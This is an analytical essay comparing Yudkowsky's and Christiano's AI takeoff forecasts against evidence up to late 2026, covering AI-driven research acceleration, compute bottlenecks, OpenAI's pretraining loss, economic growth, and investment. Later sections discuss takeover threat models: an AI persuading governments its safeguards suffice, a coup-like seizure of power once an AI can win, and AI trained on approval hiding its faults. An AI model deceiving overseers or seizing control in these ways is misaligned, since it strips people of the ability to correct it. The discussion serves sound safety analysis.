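The third column measures takeoff from the point when AI can do 20% of AI research. He expected AI to reach that point before it could do 20% of the work in the whole economy, so the takeoff is longer by this measure. The last column uses a scenario in which training AGI with 2020 algorithms would take about 10^31 operations, compared with his median estimate of 10^36.

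One researcher made these judgements before most of the events that now bear on them, and he described the three-month figure as especially shaky. His conclusion that a takeoff could be short without any jump has lasted. He gave about a 15% chance of a takeoff of less than a year even if progress were entirely continuous. The model provides no support for a takeoff lasting days, but he did not build it to find one, because he assumed that ability rises smoothly with effective compute.

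Davidson's later work, at Forethought, is about a *software-only intelligence explosion*, in which AI improves AI software so fast that the supply of chips hardly changes in the meantime. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes a 2025 paper in which Eth and Davidson consider AI that keeps adjusting its own design so that each successor takes less time to train. They do not suggest that this could continue forever, but if it did, the time per generation would shrink to zero and ability would grow to infinity.

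In November, Davidson (2026) considered an objection to the idea of a software-only explosion in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* Many new algorithms help small training runs only a little and large ones a lot. In his hypothetical example, one technique makes a run of 10^20 operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10^25 operations four times as efficient. Some of the progress that people credit to algorithms may therefore depend on growing computing power and would not continue without it. Davidson thinks this counts only slightly against a software-only explosion, because he guesses that AI companies measure their progress every few months, too short a time for the growth in computing power to distort the figures much. He wants the companies to publish the data that would show whether he is right.

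### Whether thinking can replace experiments

Even if good ideas keep coming, researchers have to test them, and testing an idea about training usually means training a model. A million AI researchers sharing a fixed stock of chips might spend most of their time waiting for results, like the astronomers in Yudkowsky's 2013 paper who think faster but get no more time on the telescope. This *compute bottleneck* is the main reason to doubt that software improvements alone could cause an intelligence explosion.

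Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the *elasticity of substitution* between them. At zero, each unit of research needs fixed amounts of labour and computing, so extra labour alone adds nothing. At higher values, researchers with more time to think can manage with fewer experiments. The table shows how many times faster research would go if labour multiplied while the computing power for experiments stayed the same, assuming the two matter equally at the start.

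| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | no limit |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the growth model, a bottleneck lowers λ. With an elasticity of 0.5, λ starts at 0.5 but falls to about 0.09 once labour has grown tenfold. Unless ideas barely get harder to find, λ is then well below β, and the explosion dies out before research has doubled in speed. With the same AI researchers but an elasticity of 1, λ never falls, and an explosion that starts can continue.

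A good reply to the bottleneck argument is that better software reduces the computing power needed for experiments as well as for AI researchers. If an AI finds a way to train a given model with half the computing power, the same chips can run twice as many experiments of that kind. But this helps only if small experiments are informative, and Davidson's point about scale makes that doubtful. An AI that tested its ideas on small models would discard many of the techniques that work only on large ones. If it had to test everything at the size of the best current models, being able to run more small experiments would not help it much.

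Progress in AI may also come less from better algorithms than from better data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models using different combinations of the publicly known training methods and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025, then tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data had made training 12 times as efficient, while better models and training methods had made it 3.7 times as efficient. If frontier companies have had the same experience, an AI trying to improve itself would have to devote much of its effort to finding, filtering or writing better text. Software could do this work too, but it is less like the self-editing program in Yudkowsky's scenarios. However, the largest training runs in the study used only 10^19 operations, so it may have underestimated the methods that work best at scale.

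### How much faster researchers are working

There is now plenty of evidence about how AI affects real researchers' work, but most of it is poor. The cleanest method is to pick at random which tasks developers may use AI on. In these trials, models from early 2025 slowed experienced open-source developers down. By February, METR (2026) had new data suggesting that more recent models speed developers up materially. This suggests that AI went from hindering skilled programmers to helping them within about a year, but programming is only one part of AI research.

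Most estimates of how much AI speeds up research as a whole are self-reported. In July, METR (2026) cited two, a gain of about fourfold from Anthropic's documentation for Mythos Preview and one of about twofold from METR's own work, and noted that both came with strong cautions. Two months earlier, METR (2026) had reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report and found that its staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed research up substantially before automating all of it. That possibility is central to Christiano's view, in which much of the speedup comes while AI is still mediocre at research.

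Anthropic reported in 2026 that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, argued that on standard economic assumptions this means individual researchers work more than twice as fast. Others at METR disagree. In the discussion of Kwa's argument, one participant said that AI let their team test more product ideas, but that they found good ones about as often as before. Another pointed out that if coding had taken half of everyone's time and the other half was a strict bottleneck, sensible researchers would have less than doubled their code output. Since they increased it eightfold, either code can substitute for other work or much of the new code is worth little.

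According to the Chinese technology site Huxiu's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026), OpenAI said that the share of two-to-four-hour tasks its agents completed unaided doubled from 23% in March to 46% in October. That still left more than half of these tasks for people to finish or rescue. Christiano expected the world to spend some time at this partly automated stage, while Yudkowsky expected it to spend hardly any.

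### Anthropic's doubled pace

In early November 2026, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. The company defines this as overall progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause. METR had just spent months investigating the same question with unusual access to the company. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks METR's findings show that Anthropic has already met the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation.

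METR measured Anthropic's progress with a version of Epoch AI's index that includes the company's internal models. By this measure, Anthropic's AI improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before. METR concluded that AI automation was probably the large majority of the reason the faster pace was continuing.

Cotra estimates that if AI progress has doubled in speed, researchers must be improving methods more than twice as fast. Progress also comes from more computing power for training, which AI has not accelerated, so better methods must account for all of the extra progress. If methods and computing power had contributed equally before, methods must now be advancing three times as fast to double the total. If methods had contributed two-thirds, they must be advancing 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three because it is uncertain how much of the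 acceleration AI caused.

Better methods in turn need both labour and experiments. Cotra assumes that these matter equally and have an elasticity of 1, as in the second row of the table above. On that assumption, labour must have grown four- to ninefold for methods to advance two to three times as fast. Easy ideas also run out sooner when research goes faster, so Cotra settles on roughly tenfold growth in labour. That is close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff informally report. Cotra says that if the acceleration compounds, the naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

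If AI labour alone has made methods advance 2.5 times as fast, that rules out a bottleneck with an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, which would allow at most a doubling. This may be the best evidence so far against the tighter versions of the compute bottleneck. Cotra had to assume an elasticity to calculate the figure of ten, so that figure is not evidence about bottlenecks.

Outsiders cannot check METR's conclusion about the cause. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to combine it.

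The blogger nostalgebraist offers another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced *reasoning models*, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Nobody credited AI coding agents with that acceleration, because the agents of 2024 were too weak. Anthropic's models did not have their own twofold acceleration until late 2025, and nostalgebraist suggests that the same change in training may have caused it. Each company has sped up once, and the frontier is not moving at four times its original pace. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) supports part of this account. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of ability and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models.

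A change in training methods could double the pace once, whereas a feedback loop should double it again. Two more years of data would easily distinguish these explanations, but by Cotra's extrapolation there may not be that much time.

In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph using only Anthropic's largest models. The points fitted a substantial jump when the Mythos models arrived, followed by a line about 1.6 times as steep as before. METR had argued against a jump alone, whereas dprkay's version combines a jump with an acceleration. With so few models, it is hard to tell a jump followed by a moderate slope from a steeper slope with no jump. Even if there was a jump, it would equal months of progress at the earlier rate, far less than the step Yudkowsky describes.

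### OpenAI's loss curve

The newest evidence concerns *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The model's *loss* measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. OpenAI reports loss as log-perplexity, the natural logarithm of perplexity. A model with a perplexity of two is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing between two equally likely options, and its loss is 0.69.

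On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the company's internal measurements in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He proposed the measure as a basis for shared safety limits. Huxiu gives some of the values, about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. OpenAI's models became transformative in mathematics and cybersecurity below 0.8, and at about 0.76 they began producing a stream of groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems.

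*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a METR analysis, fits two straight lines to the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since then, 7.1 times as fast. Under standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the resources spent on training, one would expect the decline to slow.

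The factor of seven does not mean that AI research is going seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The company was improving its models in other ways, mostly through reinforcement learning, which the measure leaves out. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of general ability. The old trend line therefore covers a period when most of OpenAI's progress didn't show up in its loss, so almost any rate of improvement would look fast by comparison.

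The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that people could have produced the bend without much help from AI. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model that arrived in March 2026, right around the time of the bend, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Once OpenAI had fixed its pretraining, it could apply that research and use the computing power it had accumulated. At the old rate, two years of progress would have lowered the loss by only 0.044, so this explanation works only if the old rate was abnormally low, as it would have been if pretraining was failing. gw does not claim to know that this happened, but considers it the explanation that alternatives must improve on.

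The measurement might also mislead. OpenAI tested its models on a fixed sample of its own code and acknowledges that the sample is small. It has also changed how its models divide text into tokens, which affects the score. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve was an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but doesn't rule it out. Anthropic has since published a curve of its own. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but warns that it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

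The most telling feature of the data for the dispute between Yudkowsky and Christiano may be that a bend in a smooth curve came with abilities that no one could have predicted from the curve. Yudkowsky said that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. This is the gap between technology and ability that he stressed in 2021. But the gains took months and several successive models, and people outside the company were using some of those models well before anything like superintelligence existed, as Christiano expected.

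Pachocki thinks AI could help bring about a burst of discoveries in pretraining as early as 2027, like the recent one in mathematics. If AI is already driving the decline in loss, the loss curve should steepen again each time OpenAI starts using a new model in its research. The curve should flatten if OpenAI has mostly been working through a backlog and that backlog runs out.

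## Whether the economy changes before superintelligence arrives

So far, AI has sped up AI research much more than it has sped up the economy. Christiano expects AI to bring in trillions of dollars in revenue and investment, and world output to grow faster, before anyone builds superintelligence. Yudkowsky expects regulation and slow adoption to keep growth on trend until then.

### Vaccines, houses and factories

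Yudkowsky thinks regulation is the main limit on economic growth today. In his 2021 exchange with Christiano, he points out that designing a vaccine takes a day, while getting permission to sell it takes years. If approval takes three years, an AI that cuts the design time from a day to an hour shortens the whole process by less than 0.1%. He considers regulation the main reason for the cost of aeroplanes and medical technology too. In his view, governments that badly wanted to double output could open their borders and let people build houses. They forbid both, and he expects them to forbid AIs from building houses as well. Flawless machine translation would remove the language barrier to trade and migration but leave the legal barriers in place.

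Yudkowsky thinks the economy now rewards cleverness only when there is enough of it to get around the bureaucracy. Someone who designed a 10% better version of e-gold, an early digital currency, would have gained nothing, because e-gold was already illegal. Digital money became worth a trillion dollars only with Bitcoin, which held off regulators for long enough. He therefore asked Christiano where there was room for a general AI revolution unless the AI could overthrow governments.

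Christiano answered by listing factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment, power lines and everything that goes into a data centre. He added that "factories" is one word for a thousand different things. Some places might refuse to build them, but he thought it unlikely that the whole world would. Yudkowsky replied that the whole developed world rejects open borders, and that regulators in different countries make almost exactly the same mistakes. He also mentioned that during the Covid pandemic, the rich countries stopped hurrying to build vaccine factories once they had most of the doses they needed.

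Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about how quickly businesses would adopt AI. In his essay, Christiano concedes that they are slow to adopt current AI, but argues that they will adopt very powerful AI quickly and less powerful AI at a speed in between. This is plausible, since an AI that can do a whole job requires less reorganisation than a tool that does a tenth of one. Yudkowsky doubted that the intermediate stage would last long enough to matter.

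Yudkowsky's examples are all things that governments control closely, and his argument requires government barriers to hold in nearly every large economy. But the four-year doubling test measures world output, so a few permissive countries might not be enough to support Christiano's view. Suppose countries with a quarter of world output let AI do whatever it could, while the rest grew at 3% a year. For world output to double in four years, the permissive countries would have to grow by about 47% a year.

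### Growth and adoption up to late 2026

World growth is still ordinary. ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026) gives the International Monetary Fund's October figures of 3.5% for 2025 and a forecast 3.1% for 2026. The IMF expects 3.4% in 2027. All three figures are within the 3–4% range that Christiano described as normal in 2021.

AI does affect these figures, mainly because companies are spending so much to build it. The IMF thinks the AI boom is offsetting the damage from higher oil and gas prices. AI hardware and related products now make up more than a tenth of world trade in goods, according to a Chinese newspaper report on the same forecast, *IMF小幅上调全球增长预期 AI投资支撑经济韧性* (中国证券报, 2026). *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares 208,000 layoffs blamed on AI with 319,000 new construction jobs at data centres. Christiano was right that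 the world would be willing to build chip plants, power lines and data centres on a large scale. However, these are inputs to AI and do not show that it can make the rest of the economy more productive, which Yudkowsky doubts.

The IMF also modelled a scenario in which AI investment pays off well, with a bigger build-out and earlier productivity gains, and world output in 2029 is 0.6% higher than in the main forecast. That is about 0.2 percentage points of extra growth a year, while doubling output in four years would take about 16 extra points a year. The IMF was not trying to model AI that can replace most workers, so the scenario is a poor guide to the effects of such AI. But it does show how far conventional economists are from expecting Christiano's version of events.

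The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. The share using it to produce goods or services rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% by late 2025 (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). The Bureau then broadened the question to cover any business function, and the share on that question rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026 (Kent Applied, *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*). Larger firms use AI more, with 40.7% of those with at least 250 employees using it, according to Willison's chart of the Bureau's data (2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*).

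Other measures of AI use by businesses are higher. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses pay for an AI product. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four rich countries for *Firm Data on AI* (2026) and found that 69% of firms use AI.

The effects are much smaller than one might expect from the adoption figures. The executives in that survey used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten said it had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the past three years. They expected it to raise productivity by a total of 1.4% over the next three years. In the Census survey, 95.7% of businesses reported that AI had not changed how many people they employed.

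All this fits Yudkowsky's forecast that growth would stay on trend, but it gives less support to his explanation. Health care is one of the most heavily regulated industries, yet 27.6% of its businesses use AI, compared with 24.6% of businesses overall, so regulators have not kept AI out of clinics. Yudkowsky could still be right about regulated products, since a clinic that writes its notes with AI cannot get a new drug any sooner, but he would be wrong to blame regulators for slow adoption in general. Much of the delay seems to come from businesses that are free to use AI but have not yet found much use for it. This delay should shrink as AI becomes more capable, as Christiano expects.

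### Trillions of dollars

In 2021 Christiano estimated that about $100 billion a year was spent on computer hardware research and more like $10 billion on AI research. He expected this spending to reach something more like trillions before the decisive system arrived. Investors would bid up the prices of AI companies and of everything needed to make chips, largely in the hope of future profit, though he thought AI's revenues would probably be in the trillions by then too. Google was already about 1% of the US economy, and in this scenario Google and its peers would make up 10–20%.

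Yudkowsky said this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. He thought investment would grow that fast mainly if AI, like Bitcoin, could make huge profits that regulators couldn't block. He could imagine a chatbot talking hundreds of millions of susceptible people into giving away much of their income, and other companies then investing trillions to copy it, but this was not what he mainly expected.

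Large technology companies are already investing heavily in AI. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports Bloomberg's count of future spending by Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. About $1.3 trillion is for leases that have not yet begun, some of which run for 30 years, and $1.9 trillion is for other orders, not all of them for data centres. Alphabet's commitments alone exceed $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier. Money already spent is a better comparison with Christiano's forecast. *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* (Morales, 2026) put that total above $1 trillion in July, with $745 billion expected for 2026 alone.

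Christiano was much closer than Yudkowsky on investment, but the scenario that Yudkowsky called prohibited also included revenues in the trillions, and AI revenues are still far below that. OpenAI put its annualised revenue at about $2 billion in 2023, $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025. If revenue kept roughly tripling every year, it would reach $1 trillion in 2029. AI spending has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, and the research firm Gartner has warned that much of it may never pay off.

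Investors have therefore committed the money well before the profits exist. Christiano expected this, while Yudkowsky's explanation of why investment would stay low assumed that profits had to come first. But $745 billion is only about 0.6% of world output. Yudkowsky had also pointed out that Tesla and Bitcoin rose enormously in value without much effect on housing or steel production. If the AI boom ended in a crash before AI had made other industries more productive, it would resemble those examples more than Christiano's forecast.

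### The Codex forecast

Christiano's most precise forecast was about Codex, a model for writing code that OpenAI had released a month before the debate. Yudkowsky thought it had "suddenly popped into existence" at a surprisingly high level. Christiano thought the first version was nearly useless and later ones would gradually improve. He guessed its value would climb quickly to some level below $10 million a year and then double every year.

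Yudkowsky declined to give a curve of his own. He said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years, or if it took a massive leap within two years and programmers adopted it everywhere. He offered to bet on "literally anything else but that" against Christiano's curve. If he had to pick somewhere for income to jump, he would pick a relatively unregulated industry such as coding tools or AI companions.

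If Codex had started at the full $10 million in 2022, Christiano's curve would give $40 million for 2024, $80 million for 2025 and $160 million for 2026, and would not reach $1 billion until 2029. Coding tools earned far more than this. In July 2024, Microsoft said that GitHub Copilot, an assistant originally built on Codex, was a bigger business than all of GitHub had been when Microsoft bought it in 2018. That implies revenue in the hundreds of millions of dollars a year. In December 2025, Anthropic said that Claude Code had reached an annual revenue rate of $1 billion six months after its general release.

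Christiano's numbers were therefore more than ten times too low by 2025, although he had offered them only as "maybe something like" what would happen. The path of growth was closer to his picture than the numbers were. Coding tools were earning hundreds of millions of dollars before any of them earned billions, and several companies were selling them. Claude Code entered a market that other products had already created, although its six-month rise could be taken for the sort of jump Yudkowsky would have bet on. Yudkowsky was right to prefer the other side of the bet, but he gets less credit than Christiano would have for being right, because Yudkowsky ruled out so little.

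Yudkowsky pointed out at the time that revenue has another weakness as a measure. When several companies sell similar tools, competition pushes prices down, so the companies may earn much less than the tools are worth to their users. Their revenue might then barely change even if the technology improved a great deal.

### Secrets and rivals

Christiano also expects heavy investment to use up easy leaps like AlphaGo's, because anyone who wants to get ahead in an industry that has spent trillions on research must compete with everyone else in it. He said his view would become more like Yudkowsky's if total spending on AI research went from $100 billion in all of history to $1 trillion in a single year. Actual spending has grown fast, but over several years.

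Yudkowsky objects that this works only if investors know where to put their money. He has written fiction about a world called dath ilan, where they do. When a pandemic like Covid appears there, the factories for mRNA vaccines already exist, because somebody worked out beforehand that they would be profitable. On Earth, nobody had built them before Covid. He thinks the path to AGI may likewise be a "secret" in Thiel's sense, while a trillion-dollar industry spends its money on something slightly different.

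Christiano thought it unlikely that the industry would be ignoring the decisive technique. In his view, machine learning is "all the same stuff", so anything that helps an AI with general problem-solving should also help with the tasks people already use AI for, which would give companies a reason to adopt it early. He said that using AI to automate AI research should certainly count as part of the path, and that companies would invest in that too.

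Reasoning models are a good recent test of whether an AI company can keep a new method to itself. OpenAI developed the first one while the industry was spending most of its money on ever-larger pretraining runs, and released it in September 2024. The method was something of a secret, though it came from one of the best-funded companies in the field. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model and described how it had trained it.

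Leads have generally stayed short since then. Even Mythos Preview, which drew special attention, was only about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws. When AI began to produce new mathematics in large quantities this autumn, the results came from both OpenAI and Anthropic. If the industry is on the decisive path, several companies have so far been on it at once, during the investment boom.

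Competition does not always erase a company's lead, however. Yudkowsky pointed to the chipmakers TSMC and, before it, Intel, which each stayed somewhat ahead of rivals that were investing billions. He also thought it "pretty un-Paul-ish" that Nvidia could charge ten times what its AI chips cost to make. Christiano agreed that the markup was about that large, but said it reflected a market that had until recently been small. He predicted that Nvidia would lose the markup and fall behind other companies exposed to AI. Instead, the AI boom made Nvidia the most valuable company in the world.

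Christiano argues that no single project would leap from nothing to a decisive strategic advantage. He reasons that if some system could improve itself to superintelligence in a day, then an earlier system, years before, could have done it in a month and would have taken off first. He adds that a rival with slightly weaker AI could have gained a large military advantage sooner and used it to take the leader's technology.

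Yudkowsky replied that this assumes everyone can control the most powerful AI they are able to build. In his scenario, the winning AI has improved itself explosively and built molecular machines. The AI of six months earlier had not achieved 95% of either, so a rival half a year behind has nothing comparable to fight with.

The faster AI improves, the larger the gap in ability that a lead of a given length creates. If AI ability doubles every year, a project that is four months ahead has AI about 26% better than its nearest rival's. If ability doubles every month, the same four months make its AI 16 times better. Competition can therefore keep leads to a few months, as Christiano expects, and still leave one project far ahead at the end. To prevent that, rivals would have to close the gap faster as progress accelerated. They might copy or steal ideas, but a leading company that feared this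 could stop releasing its best models.

### Output as a yardstick

Daniel Kokotajlo, who expects superintelligence sooner than most forecasters do, thinks people should watch for the *point of no return*, when they lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI, instead of watching gross domestic product (GDP). Some AI capabilities would bring about that point and some would speed up economic growth, each after a delay. Nobody has shown that these are the same capabilities or that the delays are equally long, so the point of no return could come years before growth picks up.

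One of his reasons is that an AI that does ordinary jobs has to be cheaper than the people who do them now, whereas a single very clever AI that guides a political faction could be worth running at $1 million a day. Another is that a war or a political takeover can be over sooner than the world economy can accelerate, because people or AIs must first design new products, test them and build factories. Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in about two years.

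A badly designed AI might not need to seize power if its main opposition is a small group of worried researchers. It would only have to help persuade governments that its safeguards are good enough, and many respected people would probably be saying so already. Kokotajlo also considers a cold war in which states keep their best AI to themselves, so that the technology that could speed up growth exists but nobody sells it.

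Kokotajlo finds a precedent in European colonialism. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, and people elsewhere could do little to reverse this. World output was still on roughly the path it had followed since antiquity. The Industrial Revolution began around 1760, and growth accelerated noticeably only around 1850. Christiano has compared a slow takeoff to the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. Kokotajlo replies that, if so, the equivalent of the colonial conquests should come before growth speeds up. He does not rely heavily on the comparison, since one could find others that support different conclusions.

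Kokotajlo would judge a takeoff by the conditions just before the point of no return. He would call it slow if there had been smaller failures to learn from, if the leading AIs were diverse and spread across many projects, if people were alarmed, and if the world had already become strange. These conditions are closer than Christiano's test to what people want to know when they ask about takeoff speed. But Christiano's test has a definite answer, while Kokotajlo admits his conditions are vague. Two observers might never agree on whether the world had become strange enough.

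That answer can mislead in both directions. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, businesses take years to adopt new AI, so growth jumps from 3% a year to 300% without passing through 30%. This counts as a fast takeoff, even though AI had been improving visibly and everyone was already alarmed. In another, a government commandeers the country's largest computing centres and suddenly produces a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI soon neutralises its opposition, but it is so expensive that output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. This takeoff would count as slow under the test, although nobody had any warning.

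Yudkowsky, too, cares little about GDP. Christiano still finds it useful for measuring whether something is "a big deal" without endless argument over which achievements count, as long as nobody treats ordinary growth as a sign that dangerous AI is far off.

### Why the test is still undecided

World output has not yet doubled within a four-year or a one-year period, so Christiano's test has no result yet. If superintelligence is near, little time remains for a four-year doubling to happen first. The table shows how fast output would have to grow after 2026 for a takeoff to count as slow, assuming growth of about 3% in 2024, 3.5% in 2025 and 3.1% in 2026.

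| First year in which world output doubles | Growth needed beforehand |
|---|---|
| 2028 | about 80% in 2027 |
| 2029 | about 37% a year in 2027 and 2028 |
| 2030 | about 25% a year from 2027 to 2029 |
| 2031 or later | about 19% a year for four years |

None of the first three rows requires a jump in AI ability, because steady progress could reach superintelligence before businesses had reorganised around the systems of 2026. The share of American firms using AI, as measured by the Census Bureau's broader question, has been rising by about eight percentage points a year. More capable AI would surely spread faster, but it would have to transform most of the world's industry within two or three years to produce the growth in the table. Anyone who expects superintelligence before 2030 should therefore expect the test to come out "fast", even if they agree with Christiano about everything else.

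Christiano foresaw something like this in 2021. Yudkowsky asked him what would follow if "all hell breaks loose" in 2025. Christiano answered that if this meant a Dyson sphere, a vast structure that captures the Sun's energy, his prediction would be wrong because some of its important assumptions would have failed. He now sees about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year, so he must also see a substantial chance that his prediction will be wrong by that standard.

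On the evidence so far, Christiano was right that investors would pour enormous sums into AI before it was decisive and that several companies would stay close together at the front. Yudkowsky was right that useful AI could spread through a large part of the economy without changing the trend in world growth. His success is provisional, because Christiano expected growth to accelerate before the most powerful systems arrived, not at any particular level of adoption. If those systems are still ten years away, ordinary growth in 2026 is only weak evidence against Christiano.

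In 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano considered betting on whether world output would grow by 10% in a single year before AI ended the world. They noticed that the bet would be unfair, because Christiano could collect as soon as such a year occurred, but Yudkowsky, as Christiano pointed out, could not win "until doom".

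## Whether lessons from weaker AI carry over to stronger AI

People who work on AI safety care about takeoff speed because it affects how much anyone can learn about dangerous AI before it exists. Their central problem is *alignment*, which means getting an AI to pursue the aims its makers intend, even when nobody is checking. A steep takeoff leaves no room for trial and error, because the last harmless AI is far weaker than the first dangerous one. In a continuous takeoff, researchers can find many of the faults of dangerous AI earlier, in AI too weak to do serious harm, and that AI can help them look for fixes.

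### Who does the safety work

Buck Shlegeris, who leads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, wrote in 2022 that in a fast takeoff, the risk of AI taking over never looks much more obvious than it does now. People who already worry about it should therefore choose research projects expecting to do most of the research themselves. In his description, they try to solve a technical problem, as researchers do in any other field.

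In a slow takeoff, many alignment problems appear in ordinary products before AGI arrives, and companies assign many people to work on them. Anyone who starts earlier is in what Shlegeris called a "weird collaboration across time" with those people. There will be more of them, but they may be careless or fail to plan ahead. The most useful task now is to predict what they will neglect. This means forecasting society as well as technology, because it depends on which problems will be obvious, to whom, and when.

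Shlegeris gave the example of proposals to use AI to help supervise other AI, such as having two systems debate in front of a human judge. He had once thought somebody needed to invent these methods. By 2022 he expected companies to adopt the simple versions anyway, since a company with a good AI will obviously use it to help check the next one. The theorists' contribution was to work out early where this approach would reach its limits.

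One reader objected that companies fix the faults their customers can see, but an AI trained by rewarding answers people like may learn to hide its faults. Facebook changes its news feed formula when users notice that it favors clickbait, but a harm that nobody traces back to the feed can go on indefinitely. By this argument, takeover risk might be no more obvious in a slow takeoff than in a fast one. Shlegeris thought that people who used AI a lot would notice when it was slightly misaligned, and that small AI disasters would alert many others.

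Another reader imagined self-driving car makers collecting 1,001 separate fixes, such as a small built-in preference for looking at street signs. The cars would behave reasonably most of the time, but almost none of this work would help align an AGI. A third reader pointed out that some research takes years however many people do it. Scientists need time to gather evidence, write good textbooks and win over stubborn colleagues, so early work can be valuable even if the field will later grow much larger.

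### Before and after

Yudkowsky does not think a slower takeoff would save anyone. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, recalls that Yudkowsky announced in a post on 1 April 2022, ostensibly as a joke, that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity" because humanity was not going to solve alignment. Yudkowsky and Soares present the case to general readers in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

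The authors say the main difficulty is "the gap between before and after" some AI becomes able to overpower humanity. Until then, people survive their mistakes and can correct them. All the testing happens before that point, but the methods have to work after it, so they conclude that "Humanity only gets one shot at the real test."

Rob Bensinger of MIRI explains the gap with a ruler who feels safe from a coup because he gives his general only one new soldier a day. If a coup takes 1,000 soldiers, the general is barely stronger on day 1,000 than on day 999, but everything the ruler has seen of the general's loyalty comes from days when a coup would have failed. Yudkowsky tells a similar story about a city that raises a dragon. The keepers have experience only with a small dragon, and they must extrapolate correctly, on the first try, to one that can defeat the army and burn the city. This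 problem is the same whether the dragon takes a day or a decade to grow, and it remains even if the city has a hundred dragons with a hundred owners.

### Collier's objection

Collier thinks the one-shot argument depends on the unstated claim that today's AI is so different from superintelligence that studying it can teach us nothing. She argues that continuous progress, even if fairly fast, would give people more than one shot.

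Collier is also suspicious of how little the argument's conclusion has changed. In 2006 Yudkowsky assumed that programmers would write an AI by hand and argued that its values would warp as it rewrote itself during takeoff. In the book, he and Soares argue that AI will have alien values because developers grow it through a training process they do not understand. One of their examples is "Sydney", the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that tried to break up a journalist's marriage. Collier complains that they do not mention how rare such hostility has become since companies learned to train it away. But she agrees that methods that worked on a 2023 chatbot may not work on far more capable systems.

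In *Contra Collier on IABIED* (the book's initials), Max Harms (2025) checked which of the book's main claims depend on an intelligence explosion and found that none do. These claims include that developers cannot reliably choose an AI's aims, that almost any aim gives an AI a reason to seek power, and that the first serious failure would be fatal. The book's disaster scenario deliberately features an AI that cannot improve itself much until humans have already lost control. Harms also thinks Yudkowsky regards current alignment research as insufficient rather than irrelevant.

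Harms compares the situation to astronomers discovering an asteroid late. Engineers have spacecraft and a lot of relevant experience, but they get only one attempt to deflect it, because everyone dies if they miss. He accepts that slow progress would give people useful practice on weaker AI, though on an easier problem. An AGI that tried to take over and failed might teach its developers something, but they would still have no experience with an AI strong enough to succeed.

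The comparison shows that we can learn a great deal beforehand and still have only one attempt, but it does not show that the attempt will fail. NASA changed the orbit of Dimorphos, a harmless asteroid, in 2022, and that practice surely improves the odds of deflecting a dangerous one. AI may be a harder case because, unlike an asteroid, it could behave differently once it is powerful enough to destroy a city.

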